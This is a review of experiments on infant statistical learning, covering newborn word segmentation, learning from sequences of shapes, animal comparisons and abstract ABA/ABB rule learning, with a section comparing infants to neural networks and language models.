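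To find out what the newborns had kept, the experimenters then played single items separated by silence, with half-minute stretches of the stream in between to prevent forgetting. For infants whose words were *dinapo*, *lutiva*, *fobumi* and *sazogu*, these items included:

| Test item | Example | Probability of second syllable given first | Probability of third syllable given second | Heard in the stream |
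|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | *dinapo* | 1 | 1 | yes |
| Edge-word | *dinava* | 1 | 0 | no |
| Part-word | *napolu* | 1 | 1/3 | yes |
| Nonword | *napodi* | 1 | 0 | no |

The newborns responded differently to *dinapo* and *dinava* than to *napolu* and *napodi*. The difference began during the first syllable, before any transition between syllables, so they knew something about which syllables begin words. The recordings showed no difference between *dinapo* and *dinava*, although *va* had never followed *na* in the stream. They also showed no difference between sequences that had occurred in the stream and those that had not. Adults who heard the same material rated the real words as more familiar than everything else, so the stream contained enough information to learn whole words.

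The researchers concluded that the newborns had segmented the stream and stored which syllables come first. A simpler possibility is that the four first syllables stood out because they were the unpredictable ones, and that newborns recognized them without knowing their position. The researchers reject this because a first syllable at the end of a nonword, such as the *di* in *napodi*, drew no special response compared with part-words. But part-words also end in first syllables (*lu* in *napolu*), so this comparison doesn't rule out the simpler explanation. There is good evidence for detection at birth, but the evidence that newborns remember a piece of a word depends on how one interprets the response to a single syllable.

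### When words have four syllables

In *Tracking transitional probabilities and segmenting auditory sequences are dissociable processes*, Benjamin, Fló and colleagues (2022) repeated the procedure with four-syllable words and a much longer exposure of about 13.5 minutes. They tested 52 sleeping newborns in two groups. One group heard a continuous stream, and the other heard the same stream with a 25-millisecond pause after each word, too short for adults in earlier studies to notice.

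The newborns who heard no pauses showed no detectable entrainment at the word rate, now once per second, and did not respond differently to words and part-words. They did respond differently to "shuffled" words, in which the two middle syllables had changed places. The newborns who heard pauses showed entrainment at the word rate and responded differently to words and part-words. Adding pauses to a random stream had no such effect, so the pauses alone did not create the rhythm. The 43 adults showed the same pattern. Without pauses, they rated words and part-words as equally familiar, and both as more familiar than shuffled words. With pauses, they rated words highest.

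Benjamin and colleagues take this as evidence that a listener can track transitional probabilities without segmenting speech into words. The finding also counts against the idea that tracking automatically causes surprise at each word boundary and that this surprise produces the entrained rhythm. In that case, the rhythm should have appeared with four-syllable words too.

However, the shuffled words were an easy test of tracking. None of their transitions had occurred in the stream, while a part-word contains one transition with a probability of 1/3 and two with a probability of 1. A newborn could notice transitions it had never heard without registering the smaller drop from 1 to 1/3 at a word boundary. It would then not be surprised at the boundaries, which would be enough to explain the missing rhythm.

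Benjamin and colleagues suggest that the limit comes from short-term memory, which holds about four items. To notice that a word has ended, a listener may need to hold the whole word and the next syllable in mind. That makes four syllables for a three-syllable word but five for a four-syllable word. They did not test this directly. They also considered whether the long exposure had made even the rarer transitions familiar, but another measure, the similarity between different infants' recordings, differed between the two groups from early in the stream.

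Whatever the cause, transitional probabilities alone were not enough here, even for attentive adults. Perruchet, a co-author of the chunking model PARSER, had already gone further, concluding in a review discussed in *Cognitive mechanisms of statistical learning and segmentation of continuous sensory input* that they are neither sufficient nor necessary for segmentation. The pauses probably worked much like the slight lengthening of a final syllable that marks the ends of words in many languages. Newborns seem able to use such a cue before they know any words.

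### Syllables and voices

Every spoken syllable carries information about who is talking as well as what they are saying. The order of syllables helps listeners find words, but the order of voices doesn't, since speakers don't take turns within a word. If newborns had a form of statistical learning specialized for language, they should learn patterns of syllables more easily than patterns of voices.

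In a 2025 experiment, Fló and colleagues combined six syllables with six synthetic voices to make 36 sounds. For 34 newborns, the syllables formed three two-syllable words, such as *petu*, while the voice changed at random from one syllable to the next. For 33 others, the voices came in pairs, with the second voice always following the first, while the syllables varied at random. Both groups first heard two minutes of a stream in which syllables and voices were random, then two minutes of the structured stream.

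The experiment also tested whether newborns separate syllable from voice at all. The stream used six voices and never used the same one twice in a row. If newborns treat *pe* in one voice and *pe* in another as unrelated sounds, then *pe* in a given voice can be followed by *tu* in any of the five other voices, each with a probability of 1/5. After *tu*, either of the other two words can start, again in any of five voices, so each possible next sound has a probability of 1/10. If newborns instead track the syllables and disregard the voices, *tu* follows *pe* with a probability of 1, and each of the two possible next words starts with a probability of 1/2. The same arithmetic applies when voices carry the structure.

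The probability falls by half at a boundary in both cases, but a newborn who tracked whole sounds would have very little data to notice the drop with. Each word occurred 80 times in two minutes, spread over 30 possible pairs of voices, so a given combination inside a word came up fewer than three times on average, and a given combination across a boundary only once or twice. Fló and colleagues expected newborns who tracked whole sounds to fail.

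Both groups learned the pattern. Their brain activity entrained to the two-syllable units, which occurred twice per second, during the structured streams but not the random ones. When they then heard single pairs in isolation, both groups responded differently to pairs from within a unit than to pairs that crossed a boundary between units. Newborns must therefore process syllables and voices separately enough to find a pattern in one while the other varies.

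A reviewer pointed out that three of the voices were male and three female, so infants might have followed the speaker's sex instead of the individual voices. Fló and colleagues checked this using the two versions of the voice stream. In one version, male and female voices followed each other with a probability of 0.5 throughout, which left no pattern of sex to learn. Newborns who heard that version still showed entrainment.

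The recordings showed no reliable advantage for syllables over voices, but a modest one would have been hard to detect because different infants heard the two kinds of stream. Adults given a similar task did better with syllables, although they also showed some learning of the voice pairs. A preference for linguistic patterns may therefore develop with experience. The difference could also come from the method, because the adults rated familiarity, while the newborns' brain activity was recorded as they slept.

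One response did differ between the two groups of newborns. About half a second after a test pair began, those who had learned syllable patterns showed an additional negative voltage toward the back of the head. The test pairs had the same acoustic properties for both groups, so the difference must come from what the infants had heard before. Fló and colleagues compare this response to the N400, a negative response that in adults is sensitive to words and their meanings. They suggest that a regular pattern of syllables, but not of voices, prompts the newborn brain to search for a word.

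The lexical interpretation goes well beyond the data. The extra response followed all the test pairs, including those that straddled a boundary, so it isn't evidence that newborns recognized the units they had learned. A reviewer also objected that nothing in the experiment involved meaning and that the response "could also be a lot of other things." Fló and colleagues acknowledged that they couldn't determine what kind of processing the response reflected, and now present the lexical search as one possible interpretation. The response does show that the two kinds of pattern affect later listening differently, even if newborns learn both equally well.

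### From six months into the second year

In *Preverbal Infants Discover Statistical Word Patterns at Similar Rates as Adults* (2020), Dawoon Choi and colleagues tracked learning in 25 six-month-olds. Entrainment to words rose quickly at first and then more slowly, along a logarithmic curve comparable to adults'. In the 18 infants who also took a behavioral test, entrainment during the stream predicted how well they later distinguished words from other sequences. As with small looking-time experiments, a significant result from so few infants is likely to overstate the strength of the connection.

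Entrainment can also be an artifact of the analysis, as *Sleeping neonates* coauthors Benjamin, Dehaene-Lambertz and Fló warned in *Remarks on the analysis of steady-state responses*. If a researcher cuts a recording into long windows, each starting one word later than the last, neighboring windows share most of their data. A random fluctuation near the word rate then falls at the same point in each of them and looks like a consistent response. Choi and Laura Batterink called the critique a valuable contribution in their reply, *Optimizing steady-state responses to index statistical learning*. Comparing the structured stream with a random one analyzed in the same way offers some protection, since the artifact should affect both. The newborn experiments included that comparison and used non-overlapping windows to measure overall entrainment.

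The results in *Infants at high and low likelihood for autism* (Godel, Fló and colleagues, 2026) don't fit neatly with the idea that learning changes little after six months, even if learning curves at that age already resemble those of adults. The researchers made 83 recordings of 44 infants between 2.5 and 22.6 months old, using three-syllable words in which the voice changed at every syllable. Nineteen infants had no parent or sibling with autism and so had a low likelihood of autism. The other 25 had a high likelihood, in most cases because an older sibling was autistic.

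Across all the infants, entrainment at the word rate emerged about 90 seconds into the structured stream. In the low-likelihood group, it was strong at three months, dipped around 12 months and recovered by 21 months, while in the high-likelihood group it stayed about the same. Poor recordings probably didn't cause the dip, because entrainment to single syllables peaked at around the same age. But only 9 to 11 low-likelihood infants contributed recordings at each visit, and the curved age trend just reached significance (p = 0.049).

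Godel and colleagues suggest that the changing voices caused the dip. Toward the end of the first year, infants get better at processing voices and may have learned that one speaker normally produces a whole word. A new voice at every syllable would then make it harder to group the syllables. Newborns, who lack this expectation, coped with changing voices in the 2025 experiment. The researchers proposed this explanation only after seeing the results, and they had no comparison stream in a single voice, so it remains a guess.

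The low-likelihood infants still responded differently to isolated words and part-words more than a second and a half after each item began. Godel and colleagues conclude that infants can learn the words even when the recording shows little sign of segmentation. This result combines all the ages, so it can't establish what the ten infants tested at 12 to 15 months remembered. The high-likelihood infants showed entrainment at the word rate, but no detectable difference afterward between their responses to words and part-words. They may not have recognized the words, or they may have recognized them and reacted less to what was new.

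Neither group showed an early response to first syllables like the one newborns showed. Godel and colleagues suggest that infants store whole word forms by three months, but note that the response's pattern across the scalp may change as the brain develops, which would make it hard to detect in so few infants.

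## Regularities in sequences of shapes and in scenes

The experiments described so far all used sound, nearly always speech. Infants' success in them could come from an ability specific to language or from one that works on any orderly input. Pictures help separate these possibilities because a row of squares and crosses contains no language.

### Three pairs of shapes

Kirkham, Slemmer and Johnson (2002), in *Visual statistical learning in infancy*, built a visual counterpart of the 1996 speech stream. They tested 16 infants each at two, five and eight months of age. The infants watched six colored shapes appear one at a time, each growing from 4 to 24 centimeters in a second to hold their attention. The shapes came in three fixed pairs. For example, a turquoise square might always precede a blue cross. Any of the three pairs could come next, so the transitional probability was 1 within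 pairs and 1/3 between them. After habituation, the infants saw paired sequences alternating with sequences that showed the same six shapes in random order, but never the same shape twice in a row.

Twelve of the 16 two-month-olds, 11 of the 16 five-month-olds and 12 of the 16 eight-month-olds looked longer at the random order. Kirkham and colleagues found no reliable difference between the ages, though they could have detected only a large one with groups this small. They concluded that infants have a general mechanism for learning statistics, which probably works from the beginning of visual experience.

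In *Visual statistical learning in preverbal infants at a higher likelihood of autism*, Bettoni, Cantiani and colleagues (2024) also found that 19 six-month-olds looked longer at random sequences (8.73 seconds) than at familiar ones (6.12 seconds). Another 19 infants, each with an autistic sibling, showed no preference.

The trouble with this design is that a random order differs from a paired one in several ways at once:

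| Property of the sequence | Paired order | Random order |
|---|---|---|
| Highest probability of one shape given the last | 1 | 1/5 |
| Share of all transitions that the most common one makes up | 1/6 | 1/30 |
| Chance that a shape returns two places later | 1/3 | 1/5 |

The last property matters because a pair could repeat immediately, producing runs such as square, cross, square, cross, which infants may find dull. Addyman and Mareschal (2013), in *Local redundancy governs infants' spontaneous orienting to visual-temporal sequences*, showed 20 five-month-olds both kinds of sequence without habituation, and the infants still looked longer at the random one.

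Scott Johnson, a co-author of the 2002 study, writes in *Mechanisms of Statistical Learning in Infancy* (2020) that the infants in that study "did not necessarily learn anything during the experiment." The same doubt applies to the later study of infants with autistic siblings, since the two groups may have differed in what they liked to look at rather than in what they had learned.

### Pairs and part-pairs

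A better test resembles the comparison of words with part-words in speech studies. The infant sees one pair from the sequence over and over, then two shapes that were adjacent only where one pair ended and the next began. Both displays alternate between two shapes, so they are equally repetitive.

Slone and Johnson (2015), in *Infants' statistical learning*, gave this test to 20 two-month-olds and 20 five-month-olds after habituating them to a sequence in which no pair repeated immediately. The five-month-olds looked longer at the part-pair (effect size 0.62), but the two-month-olds showed no reliable difference (0.20). Few of the younger infants dropped out from fussiness, so the task probably hadn't overwhelmed them.

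The pairs in this experiment had also occurred twice as often as the part-pairs, so the result doesn't show whether the five-month-olds tracked probability or frequency. Slone and Johnson describe an earlier study by Marcovitch and Lewkowicz that separated the two. Some pairs in its sequence were common but weakly predictive, and others were rare but highly predictive. Infants aged 4.5 and 8.5 months recognized both kinds, while those aged 2.5 months recognized neither. Kirkham and colleagues cite another experiment, from a 2001 conference, in which eight-month-olds distinguished pairs from part-pairs that had occurred just as often.

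The evidence supports the 2002 claim for infants of about five months and older, who can find units in a sequence of shapes. The only evidence for two-month-olds is that they prefer random order, which may not require learning.

Researchers have also used shapes to test whether infants track transitions or store chunks. Johnson describes three experiments that he and Slone published in 2018. In one, eight-month-olds watched a sequence containing triplets of shapes and then saw a real triplet, a part-sequence and an "illusory" triplet. Like Endress and Mehler's phantom words, the illusory triplet had never occurred, but its transitions were as probable as those of the real one. Adults had shown no preference for real words over phantom words, but the infants recognized only the real triplet, as expected if they had stored it as a unit.

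Another experiment tested pairs taken from inside a triplet. An infant who has stored the whole triplet should not recognize such a pair as a unit, whereas an infant who tracks transitions should. Eight-month-olds did not recognize these embedded pairs when the sequence contained one triplet and one pair, but they did when it contained two of each and they had no extra time to learn them. Johnson infers that infants learn transitions first and build chunks from them later. These results are more direct evidence for stored units than the listening times for words and part-words, but they come from experiments with shapes in one laboratory.

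### Newborns and the limit of four shapes

Bulf, Johnson and Valenza (2011), in *Visual statistical learning in the newborn infant*, used the random-order design with 48 newborns in a maternity ward, who were on average 38 hours old. Half saw six black-and-white shapes in three pairs, and the other half saw four shapes in two pairs. Each shape appeared for two seconds. At test, the familiar and random sequences played side by side.

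| Shapes in the sequence | Looking at random order | Looking at familiar order |
|---|---|---|
| Four | 30.26 seconds | 19.49 seconds |
| Six | 24.05 seconds | 25.88 seconds |

Only the newborns who saw four shapes preferred the random order. Bulf and colleagues offer three explanations for why those who saw six did not. Six shapes may have been more than newborns can hold in visual memory, the longer list may have made it harder to attend to the relevant shapes, or the newborns may have seen each pair too few times. Both groups took a little over a minute to habituate. At two seconds a shape, the four-shape group saw each pair about eight times, and the six-shape group only five or six times.

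By comparison, newborns in Fló and colleagues' 2025 experiment heard 480 syllables in two minutes. The newborns who failed with six shapes had much less to learn from, so their failure does not show that newborns learn less well by eye than by ear.

Addyman and Mareschal's objection applies here too. With only two pairs, a pair repeated immediately half the time, so the four-shape sequence was especially repetitive. A newborn who tired of repetition would behave just as these newborns did. Ruling this out would require showing newborns the two sequences without habituating them first, or testing them on single pairs.

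### From sequences to scenes

Objects in the world usually appear side by side, and a cup belongs with a saucer because the two tend to be found together. Fiser and Aslin (2002), in *Statistical learning of new visual feature combinations by infants*, therefore habituated nine-month-olds to scenes containing several shapes at once. Because the shapes were not linked by order in time, the infants could learn only which ones tended to appear together.

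Two statistics can describe a link between two shapes. Joint frequency is how often they appear together, and conditional probability is how likely one is to be present given the other. Suppose an infant sees 100 scenes, and a star and a ring appear together in 20 of them, as do a cross and a moon. The joint frequencies are equal, so an infant who only counts pairings can't tell the two pairs apart. But if the star never appears without the ring, while the cross appears in 40 scenes, the probability of seeing the ring given the star is 1, and the probability of seeing the moon given the cross is only 1/2.

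The infants Fiser and Aslin tested looked longer at pairs of shapes that had appeared together more often. They also looked longer at pairs with higher conditional probability, so they were tracking more than how often shapes appeared together. They preferred the more familiar combinations, whereas the infants who watched sequences had preferred novel ones. *Statistical Learning Across Development* points out that conditional probability is more useful than joint frequency for anticipating what comes next, since two shapes may appear together often only because both are common.

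Some regularities combine space and time, as when a shape's location predicts where the next one will appear. Kirkham and colleagues (2007) recorded eight-month-olds' eye movements as they watched such a sequence and found that the infants became faster at looking toward predictable locations. Johnson reports that five-month-olds showed no sensitivity to the spatial pattern, that eight-month-olds learned the sequence when color and shape accompanied location, and that 11-month-olds could learn from location alone. Learning where things will appear seems to develop later than learning which shape follows which.

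Adults can apply regularities they learn from a sequence of shapes to shapes arranged in space. *Statistical Learning Across Development* describes experiments in which adults watched triplets of shapes, one shape at a time, and then showed that they had learned the triplets when the same shapes appeared together in a static arrangement. None of these studies has shown comparable transfer in infants.

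### Six shapes a second

Except in the eye-movement study, infants revealed what they had learned only afterward, by how long they looked. Capparini, Fourdin and colleagues (2026), in *The infant brain rapidly entrains to visual statistical regularities during stimulus exposure*, measured the response during exposure instead, with the entrainment method that others had used for speech. They recorded from 30 infants between four and six months old while shapes faded in and out at a rate of six per second. Ten infants took part in each of three conditions, all with the same eight shapes:

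| Condition | Arrangement of the shapes | Probability of second shape given first | Response at the pair rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paired | Four fixed pairs | 1 | 1.87 |
| Position only | Four shapes always first, four always second, in any combination | 1/4 | 1.36 |
| Random | No pairs | 1/7 | 0.90 |

A brain that registers the pairs should respond three times a second. The last column gives the strength of that response relative to activity at neighboring frequencies, so a value of 1 means no response. Capparini and colleagues averaged the activity at 3 and 9 cycles per second, because a response that repeats three times a second but isn't a smooth wave also has components at multiples of that rate. Most of the effect came from 9 cycles per second. At 3 cycles per second alone, no difference between conditions remained significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

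Infants in both structured conditions responded more strongly at the pair rate than infants who saw random sequences. The response was clearly stronger for fixed pairs than for position alone only on the first trial, and the two conditions did not reliably differ over the whole session. All three groups responded similarly to single shapes, so the infants in the random condition had not simply paid less attention.

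The response to pairs was already there on the first trial, which lasted 24 seconds and contained each pair at most 18 times. Capparini and colleagues had expected it to grow as infants learned, as the response to words had grown in Choi and colleagues' six-month-olds, but the ratio of the pair response to the single-shape response stayed flat throughout. By the ninth trial, the three conditions no longer differed. All the activity came from the back of the head, over the visual areas. Capparini and colleagues therefore interpret the result mainly as bottom-up detection, in which the visual system responds to structure in its input, rather than as the gradual build-up of knowledge. They acknowledge that infants might instead have learned the pairs within the first trial, too fast for a trial-by-trial measure to detect.

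The infants may not have needed to detect a pattern. In both structured conditions, four shapes always came first and the other four always came second. A yellow circle and an orange star might produce a stronger response in the visual system than a blue cross and a purple diamond. If the bright shapes mostly came first, the brain's response would rise and fall three times a second without any learning. Capparini and colleagues paired the shapes at random for each infant, but this doesn't solve the problem, because their measure registers the strength of the rhythm regardless of which position drew the larger response. Such a rhythm would appear at once, stay in the visual areas and occur in both structured conditions, much as they found. It would not easily explain why fixed pairs produced a stronger response than position alone on the first trial, but that difference comes from ten infants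 per group and was only just significant (p = 0.043).

### One mechanism or several

Infants also find units in sequences of tones. In a 1999 study, which both Kirkham and colleagues and *Statistical Learning Across Development* describe, Saffran and others replaced each syllable of their artificial language with a tone. Eight-month-olds and adults distinguished the "tone words" from part-words about as well as listeners had with syllables. These results and those for shapes make it hard to argue that statistical learning is specific to language. But "domain-general" could mean either that a single mechanism serves every sense or that each sense has its own system that does a similar computation.

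The senses clearly differ in their limits on learning, whereas a single mechanism should have similar limits across the senses. *Statistical Learning Across Development* describes a study in which Conway and Christiansen presented adults with the same artificial grammar in three forms. The adults learned it about equally well from a series of tones and from colored squares laid out in a row, but less well from colored squares that appeared one after another. Hearing therefore seems suited to patterns in time and vision to patterns in space.

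Learning also depends on how fast the items appear. Emberson and others mixed a stream of shapes with a stream of spoken syllables and told adults which to attend to. The adults learned only from the syllables when items in a stream came every 375 milliseconds, and only from the shapes when they came every 750 milliseconds. At neither speed did they learn from a stream they weren't attending to. The classic infant experiments used rates suited to each sense, 270 syllables a minute in 1996 and 60 shapes a minute in 2002, so this difference isn't visible in their similar results. Capparini and colleagues showed shapes every 167 milliseconds, even faster than the 375-millisecond rate at which the adults learned nothing from shapes. This is another reason to doubt that the infants' brain response reflects the kind of learning that looking times measure. Capparini and colleagues also cite a study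 that compared the two senses directly in infants and found weaker learning from sights than from sounds.

Supporters of a single mechanism reply that if vision registers the order of rapid events poorly, a shared learner would get worse data from the eyes than from the ears, so its performance would differ even if it used the same computation for both. Perception does filter what learners can use. When Creel and others interleaved two streams of tones, adults missed the triplets within each stream until a difference in pitch or timbre separated the streams. In a visual experiment by Fiser and others, a shape passed behind a screen and two shapes came out, one straight ahead and one at an angle. Both followed the original shape equally often, but adults learned to associate it with the one it appeared to have become, which depended on its speed. Neither finding shows whether one system or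 several do the learning.

Johnson cites studies in which infants who did better on visual sequence tasks had larger vocabularies, in one case 16 months later, and in which visual learning in six- to eight-year-olds predicted how well they understood syntax. Visual learning did not show the same link with general measures of cognitive development and IQ. These results fit a mechanism shared by sight and language, though a common cause such as steady attention could also produce the correlations.

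Capparini and colleagues found activity only over visual areas, while recordings from inside adults' brains showed responses to speech statistics in the temporal lobe and to particular words in the hippocampus. Together, these results suggest that each sense may detect regularities in its own areas and then pass the result to a shared memory system. For infants this remains a conjecture, because scalp electrodes pick up little from deep structures such as the hippocampus.

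### Tamarins, chicks and honeybees

Other species also succeed at these tasks. Kirkham and colleagues describe an experiment by Hauser, Newport and Aslin in which cotton-top tamarins, a species of monkey, heard the syllable stream from 1996. Like the infants, the monkeys showed more interest in nonwords and part-words than in words. Rats can also learn from streams of speech, though apparently by using the frequency of syllable pairs.

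Experimenters can control everything a newly hatched chick has seen, which they cannot do with a human infant. In *Statistical learning in domestic chicks is modulated by strain and sex*, Santolin, Rosa-Salva and colleagues (2020) kept 128 chicks in darkness until they watched two pairs of shapes for two hours. Chicks become attached to the first conspicuous thing they see, a process called imprinting, so the researchers then let each chick choose between a screen with the familiar sequence and one with the same shapes in random order. Females spent 64 percent of their choice time near the familiar sequence, while males spent 46 percent, which did not differ reliably from chance.

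In an earlier experiment by the same group, chicks of another strain, both male and female, had preferred the random order. Chicks had also succeeded with six shapes, where human newborns failed, but the chicks had two hours of exposure and the newborns one minute, and a chick's visual system is more mature at birth. Another laboratory, which did not separate the sexes, found no learning. Santolin and colleagues suggest that opposite preferences in males and females could have canceled out there, but they proposed this only after the fact. Their experiments also share the weakness of the random-order test, since a liking for repetitive sequences could vary with sex and strain without any learning.

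Animals such as tamarins can also find units in a stream, which is evidence that doing so doesn't require a faculty specific to human language. Infants may still find words this way, since a general ability can be used for language. But as Kirkham and colleagues acknowledge, an ability that tamarins share can't by itself explain why only humans acquire language. Humans must also learn in a different way or make richer use of what they learn.

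Species may also reach the same result in different ways. In *Structuring the World*, Tabas, Fiser and colleagues (2026) discuss a comparison of honeybees, human infants and human adults that used the same kind of multi-shape scenes. The bees generalized to new situations as successfully as the humans. They first learned how often single shapes appeared and then which shapes appeared together, but showed no sign of learning conditional probabilities. Humans became sensitive to the larger combinations first and to their parts later, if at all. Tabas and colleagues suggest that sensitivity to conditional probability may be critical to higher human cognition.

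The other animal experiments can't show whether that sensitivity is unique to humans. The part-words that the tamarins heard were both rarer and less predictable than the words, and the chicks' pairs also differed from random neighbors in both frequency and predictability. An animal could have passed either test by tracking only how often things occurred together.

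## Whether infants learn abstract patterns such as ABA and ABB

The regularities in the experiments so far all linked particular items, such as *da* after *bi* or a cross after a square. But speakers also apply grammar to new words. A child who learns that a toy is called a blicket can ask for two blickets. Psychologists have looked for the beginnings of this ability in infants using patterns much simpler than the English plural.

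### Why new syllables matter

A transitional probability describes how often one particular syllable follows another. An infant who has never heard *wo* or *fe* has no counts from which to calculate one, so *wo fe wo* and *wo fe fe* are equally unfamiliar by this measure.

In *wo fe wo*, *ga ti ga* and *li na li*, the last syllable repeats the first. Psychologists call this pattern ABA, where A and B stand for any two different syllables, and they call the pattern of *ga ti ti* ABB. A description that also covers new syllables seems to need variables, which are placeholders that can hold any content. If X, Y and Z hold the three syllables in order, then ABA means that X equals Z, and ABB means that Y equals Z.

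### Three experiments with seven-month-olds

In 1999, Gary Marcus and colleagues tested whether seven-month-olds could learn patterns such as ABA and ABB. In their basic design, 16 infants listened to about two minutes of three-syllable sequences. Half of the infants heard only ABA and the other half only ABB. There were 16 different sequences, each played three times, with a quarter of a second of silence between syllables and a longer pause between sequences. The headturn test that followed used only new syllables. Infants heard *wo fe wo* and *de ko de*, which follow ABA, and *wo fe fe* and *de ko ko*, which follow ABB. They listened longer to the pattern they had not been trained on.

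Marcus and colleagues noticed a flaw in these materials. Some training sequences, such as *li ti li*, had a voiced consonant (one made with vibrating vocal cords), then an unvoiced one, then a voiced one, and so did the test sequence *wo fe wo*. Infants could have learned that order of sounds instead of ABA. The researchers repeated the experiment with training syllables that all had voiced consonants, which gave no information about how voiced and unvoiced sounds combine. Infants might also have noticed only whether a syllable came twice in a row, as it does in ABB but not in ABA, so a further experiment compared AAB with ABB, which both contain an immediate repetition.

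The effect sizes below are those that Visser, Geambasu and colleagues (2026) give in *ManyBabies 3*, a large replication discussed later in this section.

| Patterns | Listening to trained pattern | Listening to other pattern | Infants who listened longer to other pattern | Effect size (Hedges' *g*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ABA and ABB | 6.3 seconds | 9.0 seconds | 15 of 16 | 1.13 |
| ABA and ABB, voicing controlled | 5.6 seconds | 7.35 seconds | 15 of 16 | 0.76 |
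| AAB and ABB | 6.4 seconds | 8.5 seconds | 16 of 16 | 1.19 |

These effects are about two to three times as large as those in the 1996 word-segmentation experiments. Marcus and colleagues acknowledged in a note that infants could tell AAB from ABB by attending only to the last two syllables, which repeat in ABB but not in AAB. They added that even noticing a repetition of new syllables requires storing one syllable and comparing the next with it, which most neural networks of the time could not do.

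They concluded that infants learn language in at least two ways, by tracking statistics such as transitional probabilities and by learning rules over variables.

### The dispute over neural networks

The conclusion challenged researchers who used neural networks to model language learning. Their standard tool was Elman's simple recurrent network, which predicts the next item in a sequence from the current item and a copy of its previous internal state. Marcus and colleagues trained one on the infants' syllables. It learned to predict the training sequences, but it could not tell the two patterns apart when they were made of new syllables.

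Alhama and Zuidema (2019), in *A review of computational models of basic rule learning*, explain why. If each syllable has its own unit in the network, the unit for *wo* is never active during training. Training pushes the connections leading to it toward zero, so the network never predicts *wo*, even after *wo fe*. Describing syllables by their phonetic features helps with only some new syllables. Suppose there are three features, each on (1) or off (0), and the training syllables are coded 111, 100 and 101. The network can predict a new syllable coded 110, because each feature had the required value in at least one training syllable, but it will never predict one coded 010, because the first feature was on in all of them.

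Marcus and colleagues argued only that neural networks without explicit variables could not distinguish the patterns. Other researchers soon produced networks that could, though each needed some help.

In *Rule Learning by Seven-Month-Old Infants and Neural Networks*, a 1999 reply, Gerry Altmann and Zoltan Dienes disputed the claim that such networks must fail. Their own network had separate input and output units for the test syllables. At test, they froze some of its internal connections, which preserved what it had learned about the pattern, and let the others keep adapting to the new syllables. Its predictions were closer to the correct syllable when sequences followed the trained pattern. Marcus objected that the network wavered between the two patterns when judged only by its most active output unit. It also needed several passes through the test items.

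Seidenberg and Elman pointed out that infants have heard months of speech before they reach the laboratory. They first trained a network on 120 syllables to signal whether each syllable was the same as the one before, then trained it to classify ABA and ABB sequences. With new syllables, its output was below 0.01 for both ABA sequences and 0.62 and 0.85 for the two ABB sequences. Marcus replied that the training signal was itself a rule, "if X equals Y, then 1." Seidenberg and Elman answered that a rule-based training signal doesn't put variables into the network, and that understanding how the network behaves matters more than whether the result is called a rule. A more serious problem with their simulation is that the infants had heard only one of the patterns, and nobody had told them the right answers.

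Other modelers gave their networks a component that detects repetition. Peter Dominey and Franck Ramus's network failed until they added one that compared each syllable with the last five. This implies that infants are born with such a detector, and some psychologists propose that people are especially sensitive to immediate repetition. In a brain-imaging study by Judit Gervain and others, newborns' brains responded differently to ABB than to sequences of three different syllables, but showed no such difference for ABA. An infant with a repetition detector could tell ABA from ABB without representing either as a relation between variables.

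The proposal that infants use variables was also incomplete because, as Alhama and Zuidema note, it did not explain how infants arrive at a rule. Every ABA sequence also fits the rule "any three syllables", so a learner needs some reason to prefer the narrower rule. Michael Frank and Joshua Tenenbaum supplied one with a Bayesian model that favors the rule under which the observed sequences are most probable. With eight syllables, for example, there are 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible sequences, and 8 × 7 = 56 of them follow ABA. Each ABA sequence is therefore about nine times as probable under the ABA rule (1/56) as under the broad one (1/512). After three such sequences, the ratio is over 700. The model explains how a learner should choose between rules, but it starts with a list of possible rules, including identity, so it does not explain where they come from.

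### Variables in language models

Language models have since learned to handle these patterns without a built-in repetition detector. In *Emergent Symbolic Mechanisms Support Abstract Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Yang, Campbell and colleagues (2025) gave Llama3-70B two complete ABA or ABB sequences and an incomplete third. The tokens came at random from the model's vocabulary, and no two examples shared any. Llama3-70B completed 95 percent of the sequences correctly.

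Yang and colleagues then looked for the mechanism in attention heads, components that carry information from one position in the text to another. They found three groups of heads that work in sequence. Heads in the early layers compare the tokens within each example and record whether the last one has role A or B, largely without recording which token it was. Heads in the middle layers predict the role that should come next. Heads in the late layers find the token that has the predicted role in the incomplete example.

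To check that the model used these roles, the researchers wrote pairs of prompts in which the same token ended each complete example but had a different role. When they copied the internal activity of the relevant heads from one prompt into the other, the model's prediction shifted toward the answer required by the first prompt's pattern, so the copied activity worked much like a variable.

Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, asked whether symbolic mechanisms come from a network's design or its training data. They trained small networks from scratch to complete ABA and ABB sequences after a single example. Then they replaced the internal code for one role with the code for the other and measured how often the network switched to the other pattern's answer, which they call the flip rate.

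| Training data | Flip rate |
|---|---|
| Two rules, 50 different tokens | 0 percent |
| Two rules, 100 different tokens | 5 percent |
| Two rules, 500 or more different tokens | close to 100 percent |
| Ten rules, 100 different tokens | 95 percent |

Networks trained on 100 tokens and two rules solved new problems well, but correct answers alone didn't show that they used abstract roles. Li and Webb tested this by making each token always play the same role in training and then reversing the roles. Networks with a small vocabulary failed, while those with a larger one succeeded. Network design mattered much less. Even multilayer perceptrons, plain networks without attention, showed the same signs of abstract roles when their training data were varied enough.

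So networks can learn something that functions like variables without having variables built in. The narrower point from 1999 still holds, since a network can do little with an input unit that has never been active. But Llama3 had already learned a representation of the tokens it was tested on, and the infants had been hearing speech for seven months before the experiment, so they may have heard the test syllables before.

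These results don't show that two minutes of listening would be enough for an infant to learn an abstract pattern. In Li and Webb's experiments, networks trained on only 200 examples learned those examples but failed on new ones. Llama3 needed only two examples, but it had first trained on an enormous amount of text.

### Averages and heterogeneity across 63 experiments

Many laboratories followed up the 1999 study, using tones, shapes, faces and gestures as well as speech. *The profile of abstract rule learning in infancy* (Rabagliati, Ferguson and Lew‐Williams, 2018) pooled 63 experiments with 1,318 infants and found an average novelty preference of 0.25, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.09 to 0.40. This is between a fifth and a third the size of the original effects.

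Results varied between studies much more than sampling error alone would explain, with the standard measure of variation at 302 rather than the expected 94 or so. Speech produced larger effects than other materials, but so did pictures of animals and other things that are meaningful to infants. When Rabagliati and colleagues controlled for meaningfulness, speech had no significant additional advantage. They found no firm evidence that infants learn patterns such as ABA and ABB from meaningless tones and shapes, although infants can learn transitional probabilities from both.

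Rabagliati and colleagues tested whether meaning matters by showing 63 infants sequences of hand gestures. Infants learned the pattern if they had first seen two people use gestures to communicate (effect size 0.49), but not if they had seen gestures made without communication or had seen no introduction. However, the three groups did not differ significantly overall, so the experiment adds little evidence that meaning matters.

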